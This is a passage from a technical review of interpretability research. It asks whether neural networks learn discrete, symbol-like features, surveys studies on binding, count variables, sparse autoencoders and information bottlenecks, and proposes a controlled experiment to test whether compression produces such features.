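Because the researchers chose the role schemes, a scheme might perform best just because it has more adjustable numbers. The best scheme for GPT-OSS had more roles than the bidirectional one in five of the six tasks, with 3,771 against 1,329 for computer code. But it also performed best on syllogisms, where it had fewer, and the neighbour scheme did not perform best on letter lists despite having 729 roles. A 2020 version of the method learned the roles instead, and doing the same for language models would be a stronger test.

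The formula can also contain more structure than the network. For example, bidirectional roles include left-to-right positions, so they could fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions. The paper acknowledges this and aims to show only that some formula of this type fits. To find out exactly what a network encodes, one would have to simplify the formula until its accuracy fell. The edits partly address this problem, since changing structure that the network does not use should not change its output.

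The results show little about discreteness, because letters, words and digits are discrete to begin with. DISCOVER also gives each pair of filler and role a fixed vector, which is either present or absent. Zhang and McCoy used their formula to build sparse autoencoders with one entry for each pair. These explained 96% of the variance on average, generally a little less than autoencoders trained in the usual way. Zhang and McCoy suggest that ordinary autoencoders have an advantage because their entries can vary in strength. But each word in the sentences they used was either present or absent, which suits on-off features.

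The results also do not show where the structure came from. The tasks required the networks to keep track of order, and the language models learned from text written by people, who combine words systematically. A network could learn binding from either the tasks or the text, even without pressure to compress its representations.

### Symbols as interactions between inputs

Other researchers use "symbolic concept" for a combination of inputs that jointly affects a network's output. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example of "green hand", meaning a beginner, in which neither word has this meaning alone. They measure the effect of a set of inputs S by masking different parts of it:

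I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(x_T), summed over every subset T of S.

Here v(x_T) is the network's score when only the inputs in T remain, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of inputs in S and T. The alternating signs remove effects already attributed to smaller sets.

Suppose that a network's score for "beginner" is 1 with both words masked, 2 with only "green", 1.5 with only "hand", and 6 with both. The joint effect is then

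I({green, hand}) = 6 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 3.5.

On its own, the word "green" contributes 1, and "hand" contributes 0.5. Adding these to the joint effect and the starting score of 1 gives 6 again. Any function can be decomposed this way, however it produces its scores, so the decomposition alone is not evidence of concepts. Li and Zhang raise this problem and look for further evidence.

They trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, and called an interaction salient if its effect was more than 5% of the largest. Each input had only about 20–80 salient interactions. The same combination tended to have similar effects on different inputs. For example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five motorbike examples shown. They cite a mathematical proof that such interactions emerge, but add that no theory guarantees that a salient interaction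 is a meaningful concept.

Whether 20–80 interactions is a small number depends on how many combinations are possible. The researchers divided each three-dimensional shape into eight to ten parts. Eighty interactions would be about 8% of the 1,024 subsets of ten parts, but almost a third of the 256 subsets of eight.

A simple function can also produce few interactions, even without symbols. If a score is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two of ten parts, only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 effects can differ from zero, even if the score varies smoothly with every part. The method makes the interactions look like a logical AND because it either keeps an input or masks it entirely. Suppose the score is the brightness of one region multiplied by that of another, and masking sets brightness to zero. Masking either region would remove the effect, but the effect would still vary by degree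 with the brightness of each region.

These interactions also describe only how a network's output depends on its input. Two networks that always gave the same scores would have identical interactions, even if only one of them used separate internal features. The method therefore does not address the binding problem, which concerns how a network's internal representations combine.

### Counts as variables

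A variable in a computer program combines with a rule in another way, because the program can replace the variable's value and continue with the new one. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a variable in small networks trained to count. Each network read between 1 and 20 items, then a signal to respond, and had to produce one response token for each item. The training data had no labels for the numbers.

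A simple program can do the task by adding 1 to a count for each item, subtracting 1 for each response, and stopping at 0. To find the count, Grant and colleagues searched for a rotation of the network's state that put the count in a few dimensions of its own. They then swapped the values in those dimensions between two runs. If the network has read seven items but receives the count from a run with three, it should produce three responses.

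When the items and responses were different tokens, this worked well for recurrent networks, which store all their information about the sequence in a single state. Swapping individual neurons was much less effective. In one network, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted behavior only 40% of the time. A neuron can therefore closely follow the count without containing enough of the number variable to control it.

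The variable was also graded. Swaps failed more often as the counts grew larger or farther apart, and the increase was fairly smooth. If the network stored each number as an unrelated symbol, there would be no obvious reason for distance to matter. Grant and colleagues note that smaller numbers occur more often in training, which might explain part of the pattern.

The analysis method affected which program the researchers found. When items and responses were the same token, a rotation no longer isolated the count well. A more flexible linear transformation reached over 95% accuracy for two different programs, one with a single count that rises and falls and one with separate counts for items and responses. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a flexible enough transformation can recover either version, and its high accuracy does not show which program the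 network learned.

The evidence about compression is mixed. The count variable was easier to isolate in wider networks, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of dimensions created it. Grant and colleagues suggest that more dimensions make it easier to keep variables apart. But small transformers, which can look back at every token, recomputed the answer at each step instead of keeping a running count. Having to summarise the past in one state may therefore make a network more likely to form a variable. However, the designs also differ in other ways, and Grant and colleagues proved that transformers with too few layers cannot rely on a running state.

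### Abstract variables in language models

Larger models also use variables that can stand for any word. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences such as "cup lamp cup, tree spoon tree, fish road". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word should be "fish"; other prompts used ABB. The model was right 95% of the time, even though the words were random and it could not rely on which words usually go together.

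Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three kinds of attention head, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and mark it as A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict that the next word should be another A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that is A in the current example, "fish", and make it the output.

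To separate a word from its variable, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word was A in one and B in the other. Copying the activations of the first two kinds of head from one prompt into its pair shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern. When they disabled the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to almost zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly all the heads were disabled.

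The variables were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but they also retained some information about the word. Like the period vectors, these outputs only approximate symbols, because they don't fully separate the role from its filler.

### Does diverse data produce the variables?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of task to investigate the cause. They estimated the average difference between the activations for ABA and ABB at the third word, then added or subtracted it in new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this switched the answer to the other pattern's answer. A high flip rate means the network uses a variable that works for many different words.

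| Change in the training data | Flip rate with less diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 100,000 examples | near 0% | 100% |
| From 50 to at least 500 different tokens | 0% | close to 100% |
| From 2 to 10 rules, with 100 tokens | 5% | 95% |
| From every token having a fixed role (A or B) to none | near 0% | 98% |

The network's design mattered much less. Removing parts of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols left the flip rate at about 90% or higher, and even a simple network without attention reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data is the main cause. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds found in Llama, so this conclusion covers only part of Llama's mechanism.

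Compression could help explain why diversity matters. The rule "the third word repeats the first" is equally short for any vocabulary, while a list of which tokens are A and which are B grows with every new token. When all tokens had fixed roles in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed when those roles were reversed, but transformers with larger vocabularies succeeded despite the reversal. We would expect this if a long list is harder to learn than a short rule.

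But diverse data also makes shortcuts less reliable, which would favour the rule even in a network with unlimited room. Li and Webb did not vary the size of the network to separate these explanations. With the smallest vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued long after the network had become accurate. The network had as much room as before, and there was no penalty on large weights. But training randomly switched off 10% of some activations, and this noise could have favoured a simpler solution.

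## How could the emergence of discrete features be tested?

A direct test would change how strongly a network has to compress its input, keep everything else the same, and check whether separate states appear. It would need data whose structure the researchers know in advance, because clusters in a language model could come from the text rather than from compression. Researchers have carried out parts of such a test, but no published study appears to combine them.

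### Partial tests

Some studies control the structure of the data but do not vary the amount of compression. *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (2020) presents a method for finding the hidden causes of brain activity and tests it on artificial recordings from 100 simulated neurons. In one test the hidden causes formed five clusters, and in another they followed a smooth curve. The method recovered both shapes, but it received a label for each recording. A version without labels often distorted the shapes.

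*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) compares two sizes of bottleneck, the narrow layer that all information in a network must pass through. The network was given observations of a pendulum, whose state consists of two continuous quantities, its angle and its speed. When the bottleneck had eight numbers, the learned representation still had only about two dimensions. This is consistent with a smooth representation, but it is weak evidence against clusters, because counting dimensions would not reveal gaps between them. The smaller bottleneck had two numbers, just enough to describe the pendulum's state, so neither bottleneck was too small to represent it.

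Other studies vary the noise. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), networks play prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. During training, their messages could take any value. The messages stayed close to a central value without noise but split into two groups with it. Shibata saw the same change in the signals about positions on a ring. However, the prisoners' messages passed through a sigmoid, and the useful information was itself discrete, such as whether one or two prisoners had already visited the room.

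### Fewer bits without tighter clusters

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) come closer to a full test of compression in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*. They trained about 500 image and text classifiers, then measured how much information each kept about its inputs and how tightly its activations clustered by class.

In half of the setups, the network added noise to its activations and learned how much to add. The loss penalized the network for keeping information about the input beyond its label, and a weight β, from 2 to 1,000, set how much correct classification mattered. Networks that kept fewer bits had looser clusters, the opposite of what would be expected if compression tightened them. The rank correlation between information and looseness was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on new data.

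A simplified version of their explanation uses a single activation. Suppose its values across the examples of one class have a Gaussian spread, and the network adds Gaussian noise. The activation then carries ½ log₂(1 + spread²/noise²) bits of information about which example was the input.

| Spread of the examples | Noise | Bits kept | Total variance within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
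| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.01 |

The first two rows keep the same number of bits, but one cluster has a hundred times the variance of the other. The last row has the tightest cluster and keeps the most information. A network can therefore discard information by adding noise instead of moving its examples closer together.

In the other setups, Adilova and colleagues fixed the noise and directly rewarded or penalized tight clusters. The overall correlation was again negative (−0.46), but was positive in two configurations of one image classifier. They suspect that how well a network generalizes affects both quantities. All their data had class labels, so the study can't show what happens to a continuous source.

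An earlier study, *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018), found the opposite relationship. It added noise of a fixed size to every hidden neuron and followed the networks during training. Whenever the information fell, the activations for each class had moved closer together. The fixed noise may explain the difference, since a network that can't add more noise has to lose information in another way.

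Goldfeld and colleagues also found that a common way of measuring compression actually measures clustering. Many earlier studies rounded the activations into bins and calculated the information from the bins. In one noiseless network with 4,096 possible inputs, the true information was always 12 bits, because each input produced different activations. The binned estimate still rose and fell during training, by amounts that depended on the bin size. Using this estimate to test whether compression produces clusters would therefore mean comparing clustering with itself.

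### Clusters from the activation function

The standard parts of a network can favor certain directions even without noise or labels. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The usual version applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to each activation separately. The alternative applies tanh to the length of the whole vector and doesn't change its direction.

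For the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, the usual version gives about (0.995, 0.999), which points almost exactly along the diagonal between the axes. The alternative gives about (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the original direction. Both functions give the same output for vectors along the axes, so the main difference is that the alternative treats all directions alike.

Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on small photographs, using a middle layer of 18 neurons. With the usual function, tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or diagonals. With the alternative, they stayed spread out. The middle layer was the same size in both cases, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference by itself. The network applied tanh only after the layer that Bird examined, so the beams didn't form simply because tanh pushed the activations against its limits.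 Training must have shaped the layer to suit the function that followed.

A beam is discrete in direction but not necessarily in strength, because activations can lie anywhere along it. Bird also judged the beams mainly from density plots. Still, the result means a test of compression should include both kinds of activation function, because if clusters appear only with the usual one, compression alone did not cause them.

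### A crossed experiment

The following proposed design combines these parts. Each input has eight independent hidden factors. A fixed rotation spreads them over 100 numbers, so that no factor can be read from a single number. An autoencoder passes the 100 numbers through a bottleneck and is trained to reproduce them with the smallest squared error. The network receives no labels and never has to choose a category.

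The factors come from one of three sources, each rescaled to a variance of 1:

- Clustered: each factor lies near +1 or −1, with a Gaussian spread of 0.5 around each before rescaling.
- Uniform: every value within a fixed range is equally likely.
- Gaussian: values follow a bell curve.

The spread in the clustered source matters because if every factor were exactly +1 or −1, there would be only 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. A noiseless network would then have at most 256 different activation vectors and would look discrete whatever it learned. Rate-distortion theory makes different predictions for the two continuous sources. The best description of a uniform quantity should use separate values, while that of a Gaussian should stay smooth.

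Each network faces one kind of pressure, at one of five levels:

- Bits: the bottleneck's activations have an average square of 1, and the network adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This limits each activation to about 5.1, 3.3, 2.0, 1.2 or 0.5 bits.
- Width: the bottleneck has 16, 8, 6, 4 or 2 neurons.
- Sparsity: the loss includes a charge for total activity, from zero to a level at which only one or two neurons are usually active.

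The limit on the average squared activation stops the network from making the noise negligible by using larger activations. A strict limit on each activation would be worse because it could push activations towards the ends of the allowed range, as the sigmoid does in semantic hashing. The sparsity penalty applies to individual neurons, so it favors the neuron axes even when the activation function does not.

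With two activation functions and ten random starts for each combination, the experiment requires 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 10 = 900 networks. That is less than twice as many as Adilova and colleagues trained, and the networks would be much smaller. A larger experiment could also vary the size of the whole network.

### Measuring the five criteria

Because the researchers know the factors, they can test each criterion for a discrete, concept-like feature directly.

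| Criterion | Measurement | Result that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Look for separate peaks along the direction that best predicts each factor | A deeper gap than in the inputs |
| On or off | Replace each feature's value with the nearer of two levels | Little increase in reconstruction error |
| A describable category | Compare the features with the known factors, across random starts | The same factors each time, with few false alarms or misses |
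| A predicted effect | Replace a feature's value with its value for another input | Only the matching factor changes in the output |
| Reuse by rule | Test combinations of factors that training left out | Errors as low as for familiar combinations |

Researchers should measure peaks before the network adds noise, because the noise could hide them. They should also search groups of directions, because a network may divide two factors jointly in a way that isn't visible in either factor alone.

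The on-off test requires putting the replaced values back into the network, as Quirke and colleagues did when they tested binary dictionaries. The rest of the network should stay frozen, because retraining could turn a continuous code into a discrete one, as it probably did in the codebook experiments.

Agreement between random starts is weak evidence by itself, because networks can become more alike without learning the real task. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained bottlenecks to predict the next step of a chaotic system, using 100 versions of a fixed random network beneath them that differed in settings such as connection strength. They then measured how independent the bottleneck's information about the system was of these settings, on a scale where 1 means no detectable dependence. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, and it still rose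 to about 0.85 when they scrambled the order of the targets or took them from a different sequence. The crossed experiment should therefore compare agreement with a scrambled version too.

The last two measurements are weaker tests of discreteness, because smooth codes can also produce sudden jumps in the output and combine their factors according to rules.

### When naming the cluster saves bits

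Comparing description lengths is a more exact test for clusters. If the data fall into groups, naming a point's group and then giving its position within that group should take fewer bits than giving its position directly.

Suppose that values gather around +1 and −1 equally often, with a Gaussian spread s around each. To record a value at a fixed fine precision, a Gaussian code needs ½ log₂ v bits plus a constant, where v is the variance that the code assumes. The two methods then cost:

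- One Gaussian for everything: ½ log₂(1 + s²) + constant.
- Cluster first: 1 + ½ log₂ s² + constant, where the 1 is the bit that names the cluster.

Naming the cluster therefore saves

½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) − 1 bits per value.

The saving is positive only if 1 + 1/s² is greater than 4, so s must be below 1/√3, or about 0.58. At s = 0.1, the saving is about 2.3 bits. This test is stricter than looking for two peaks, which exist whenever s is below 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the clusters overlap so much that naming them takes more bits than it saves.

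The same calculation works for data without clusters if the code instead records which side of zero each value is on. The table also shows the variance left unexplained when the best two values replace the original ones, which is a baseline for the on-off test.

| Distribution | Bits saved by naming the cluster or side | Variance left after using two values |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.27 | 36% |
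| Uniform | 0 | 25% |
| Clusters with a spread of 0.5 | 0.16 | 19% |
| One coordinate of a circle | 0.20 | 19% |
| Clusters with a spread of 0.1 | 2.33 | 1% |

Splitting a uniform quantity in half saves nothing overall. Each half has a quarter of the variance, which saves one bit per value, but it takes one bit to record which half the value is in. A test along only one direction can mislead. Points spread evenly around a circle have no gaps, but their horizontal positions pile up at the left and right edges, so the test shows two peaks and a small saving. Examining both coordinates together reveals the circle.

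In the proposed experiment, the clustered source starts with a saving of only 0.16 bits per factor. If the bottleneck's activations gave a saving of 1 or 2 bits, the network would have sharpened the clusters. If the activations for uniform data gave a clear saving, and the circle explanation failed, the network would have created clusters that the data lacked. Either way, researchers should fit the codes on some examples and calculate the saving on others, because a code with more clusters can always fit the examples it was fitted on better.

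### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending someone a network's activations as a message in two parts. One part lists the SAE's active entries and their strengths for each token, and the other is the decoder, which turns this list back into activations. The decoder's length counts too, but it hardly matters for a large dataset because the message needs to include the decoder only once. For each token, an upper limit on the length of the list is roughly

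L × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where L is the number of active entries, D is the size of the dictionary, and B is the number of bits for each strength. Making an SAE sparser reduces L, but usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same accuracy, so each active entry takes more bits to name.

The main example from Ayonrinde and colleagues is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on average. Each active entry takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. An SAE could also have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. Their figure matches 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied two terms that should be added. The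 25,000-entry SAE still has the shortest description after this correction, but it loses 7% of the variance, while the other two methods lose none.

To choose between SAEs, they follow these steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs of different sizes and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the strengths more and more coarsely until the error becomes too large.
4. Calculate how many bits the rounded strengths need, using short codes for common values, and choose the SAE that needs the fewest.

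The SAE that gave the shortest description of handwritten digits had entries that looked like pen strokes, which many digits could share. Denser SAEs had entries for small fragments, while sparser ones had entries that resembled whole digits from the training set.

Description length can also limit needless splitting. Suppose two on-off features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. An SAE could have one entry for each feature, or three entries: "only A", "only B" and "both". The table shows how many bits are needed to record whether each entry is active.

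| How often A and B occur together | Active entries, two-entry SAE | Active entries, three-entry SAE | Bits, two-entry SAE | Bits, three-entry SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly linked) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-entry SAE always has fewer active entries, so a sparsity rule favors it even when A and B are unrelated. Description length favors it only when A and B often occur together.

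A short description does not show that the features are on or off, because part of it records how strongly each one is active. In the GPT-2 example, these strengths account for 65 × 7 = 455 of the 1,405 bits. A binary dictionary of the same size would not need those bits, so it could use up to 96 active entries and still give a shorter description. If one matched the SAE's accuracy within that limit, it would be good evidence for on-off features. When rounding the strengths for the digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues kept roughly 5 bits per active entry, enough for 32 levels, which suggests that the strengths carried much more than a yes or no.

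### Benchmarks with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't tell whether a short description is also the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) address this in *SynthSAEBench* by generating activations from features they choose. Their standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are active much more often than others, and many belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is.

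SAEs with 4,096 entries were trained, and each entry was treated as a detector for the feature whose direction it matched best. The best SAE design reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate. Allowing more active entries reduced missed cases but increased false alarms.

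Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same, a control that studies of language models lack. With fewer dimensions, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. One design, which picks its entries one after another, reconstructed them better but identified the features less well, because it had learned to exploit the overlap between directions. An analysis can therefore seem to improve as compression increases even though the features it finds become less accurate.

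Rankings on the benchmark also depend on how researchers set it up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best features from Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own settings and 100 active entries, a top-k SAE scored 0.825 for similarity between true and learned directions, and a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.375.

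The benchmark can test whether a method finds discrete features, but not whether it reports them where none exist. The benchmark first switches each feature on or off at random, and a feature's strength when on usually stays fairly close to an average of 4 to 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave features that lie along curves and surfaces to future work. It would be useful to add a matching set of activations built from circles, with no gaps anywhere. If an SAE found equally convincing categories in both sets, its categories would not be evidence of discreteness.

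### Controls

The same measurements should also be made where the answer is known or where learning can't have supplied it:

- Untrained networks: any clusters must come from the inputs, the architecture or the analysis. Features in random transformers have already shown why this matters.
- Shuffled data: mixing up each input number separately across examples keeps its own distribution but breaks its links with the others. Features that survive do not depend on those links.
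- Raw inputs: if the same analysis finds equally clear clusters before the network has done anything, the network did not create them.
- A source with no discrete structure: the Gaussian factors show how often a method reports clusters by mistake.

The last control would catch methods that must produce categories. In *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (2018), a network has some continuous units and a separate unit that must take one of a fixed number of values. What the network used this unit for depended on how many values were available. With fewer than ten values for handwritten digits, it gave similar digits, such as 4 and 9, the same value. With more than 100 values for pictures of faces, it began to use them for the angle of the face, dividing a continuous quantity into categories.

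Researchers also need a control that should succeed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with deliberately damaged ones, including two with random weights and one with its directions shuffled among its entries. It also includes a perfect "oracle" that has the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. On a good test, the oracle should score highest and the damaged SAEs lowest. For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training three partly frozen versions alongside the full one, with the same data and settings. In the crossed experiment, the oracle's equivalent would be a network with a binary code built in by hand. If the measurements missed that code, their failure to find clusters elsewhere would be weak evidence that none exist.

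### Rival predictions

Four explanations of discrete features make different predictions about this experiment.

| Explanation | Clustered data | Uniform and Gaussian data | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression creates discreteness | Clusters sharpen as pressure rises | Clusters appear as pressure rises, at least for uniform data | Continuous data stay smooth at every level of pressure |
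| Compression reveals discreteness in the data | Clusters sharpen and match the known factors | No clusters | Clusters ignore the known factors, or continuous data form clusters that the controls lack |
| The method creates discreteness | Clusters change with the activation function or dictionary | Clusters appear even without pressure or training | Clusters grow with pressure in every design and are missing from the controls |
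| The structure is continuous | Gaps are no deeper than in the inputs | No clusters | Gaps deepen, and two levels can replace the activations at little cost |

The three pressures could have different effects. For example, noise might produce clusters while a narrow bottleneck only bends or mixes the factors. That would mean discrete features emerge from a shortage of bits rather than a shortage of neurons.

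Comparing uniform with Gaussian data would help to explain any clusters that appear. If clusters formed only for the uniform data as the number of bits fell, the networks would be behaving as rate-distortion theory predicts. If they also formed for the Gaussian data, the architecture or the training would be a more likely cause. If they formed for neither, the theorem would still hold for ideal codes, but it would not describe what these networks learn. A sudden change at some level of compression pressure would not be enough to show that discrete features had emerged, because even a Gaussian has a critical β at which its best description changes abruptly but remains smooth.
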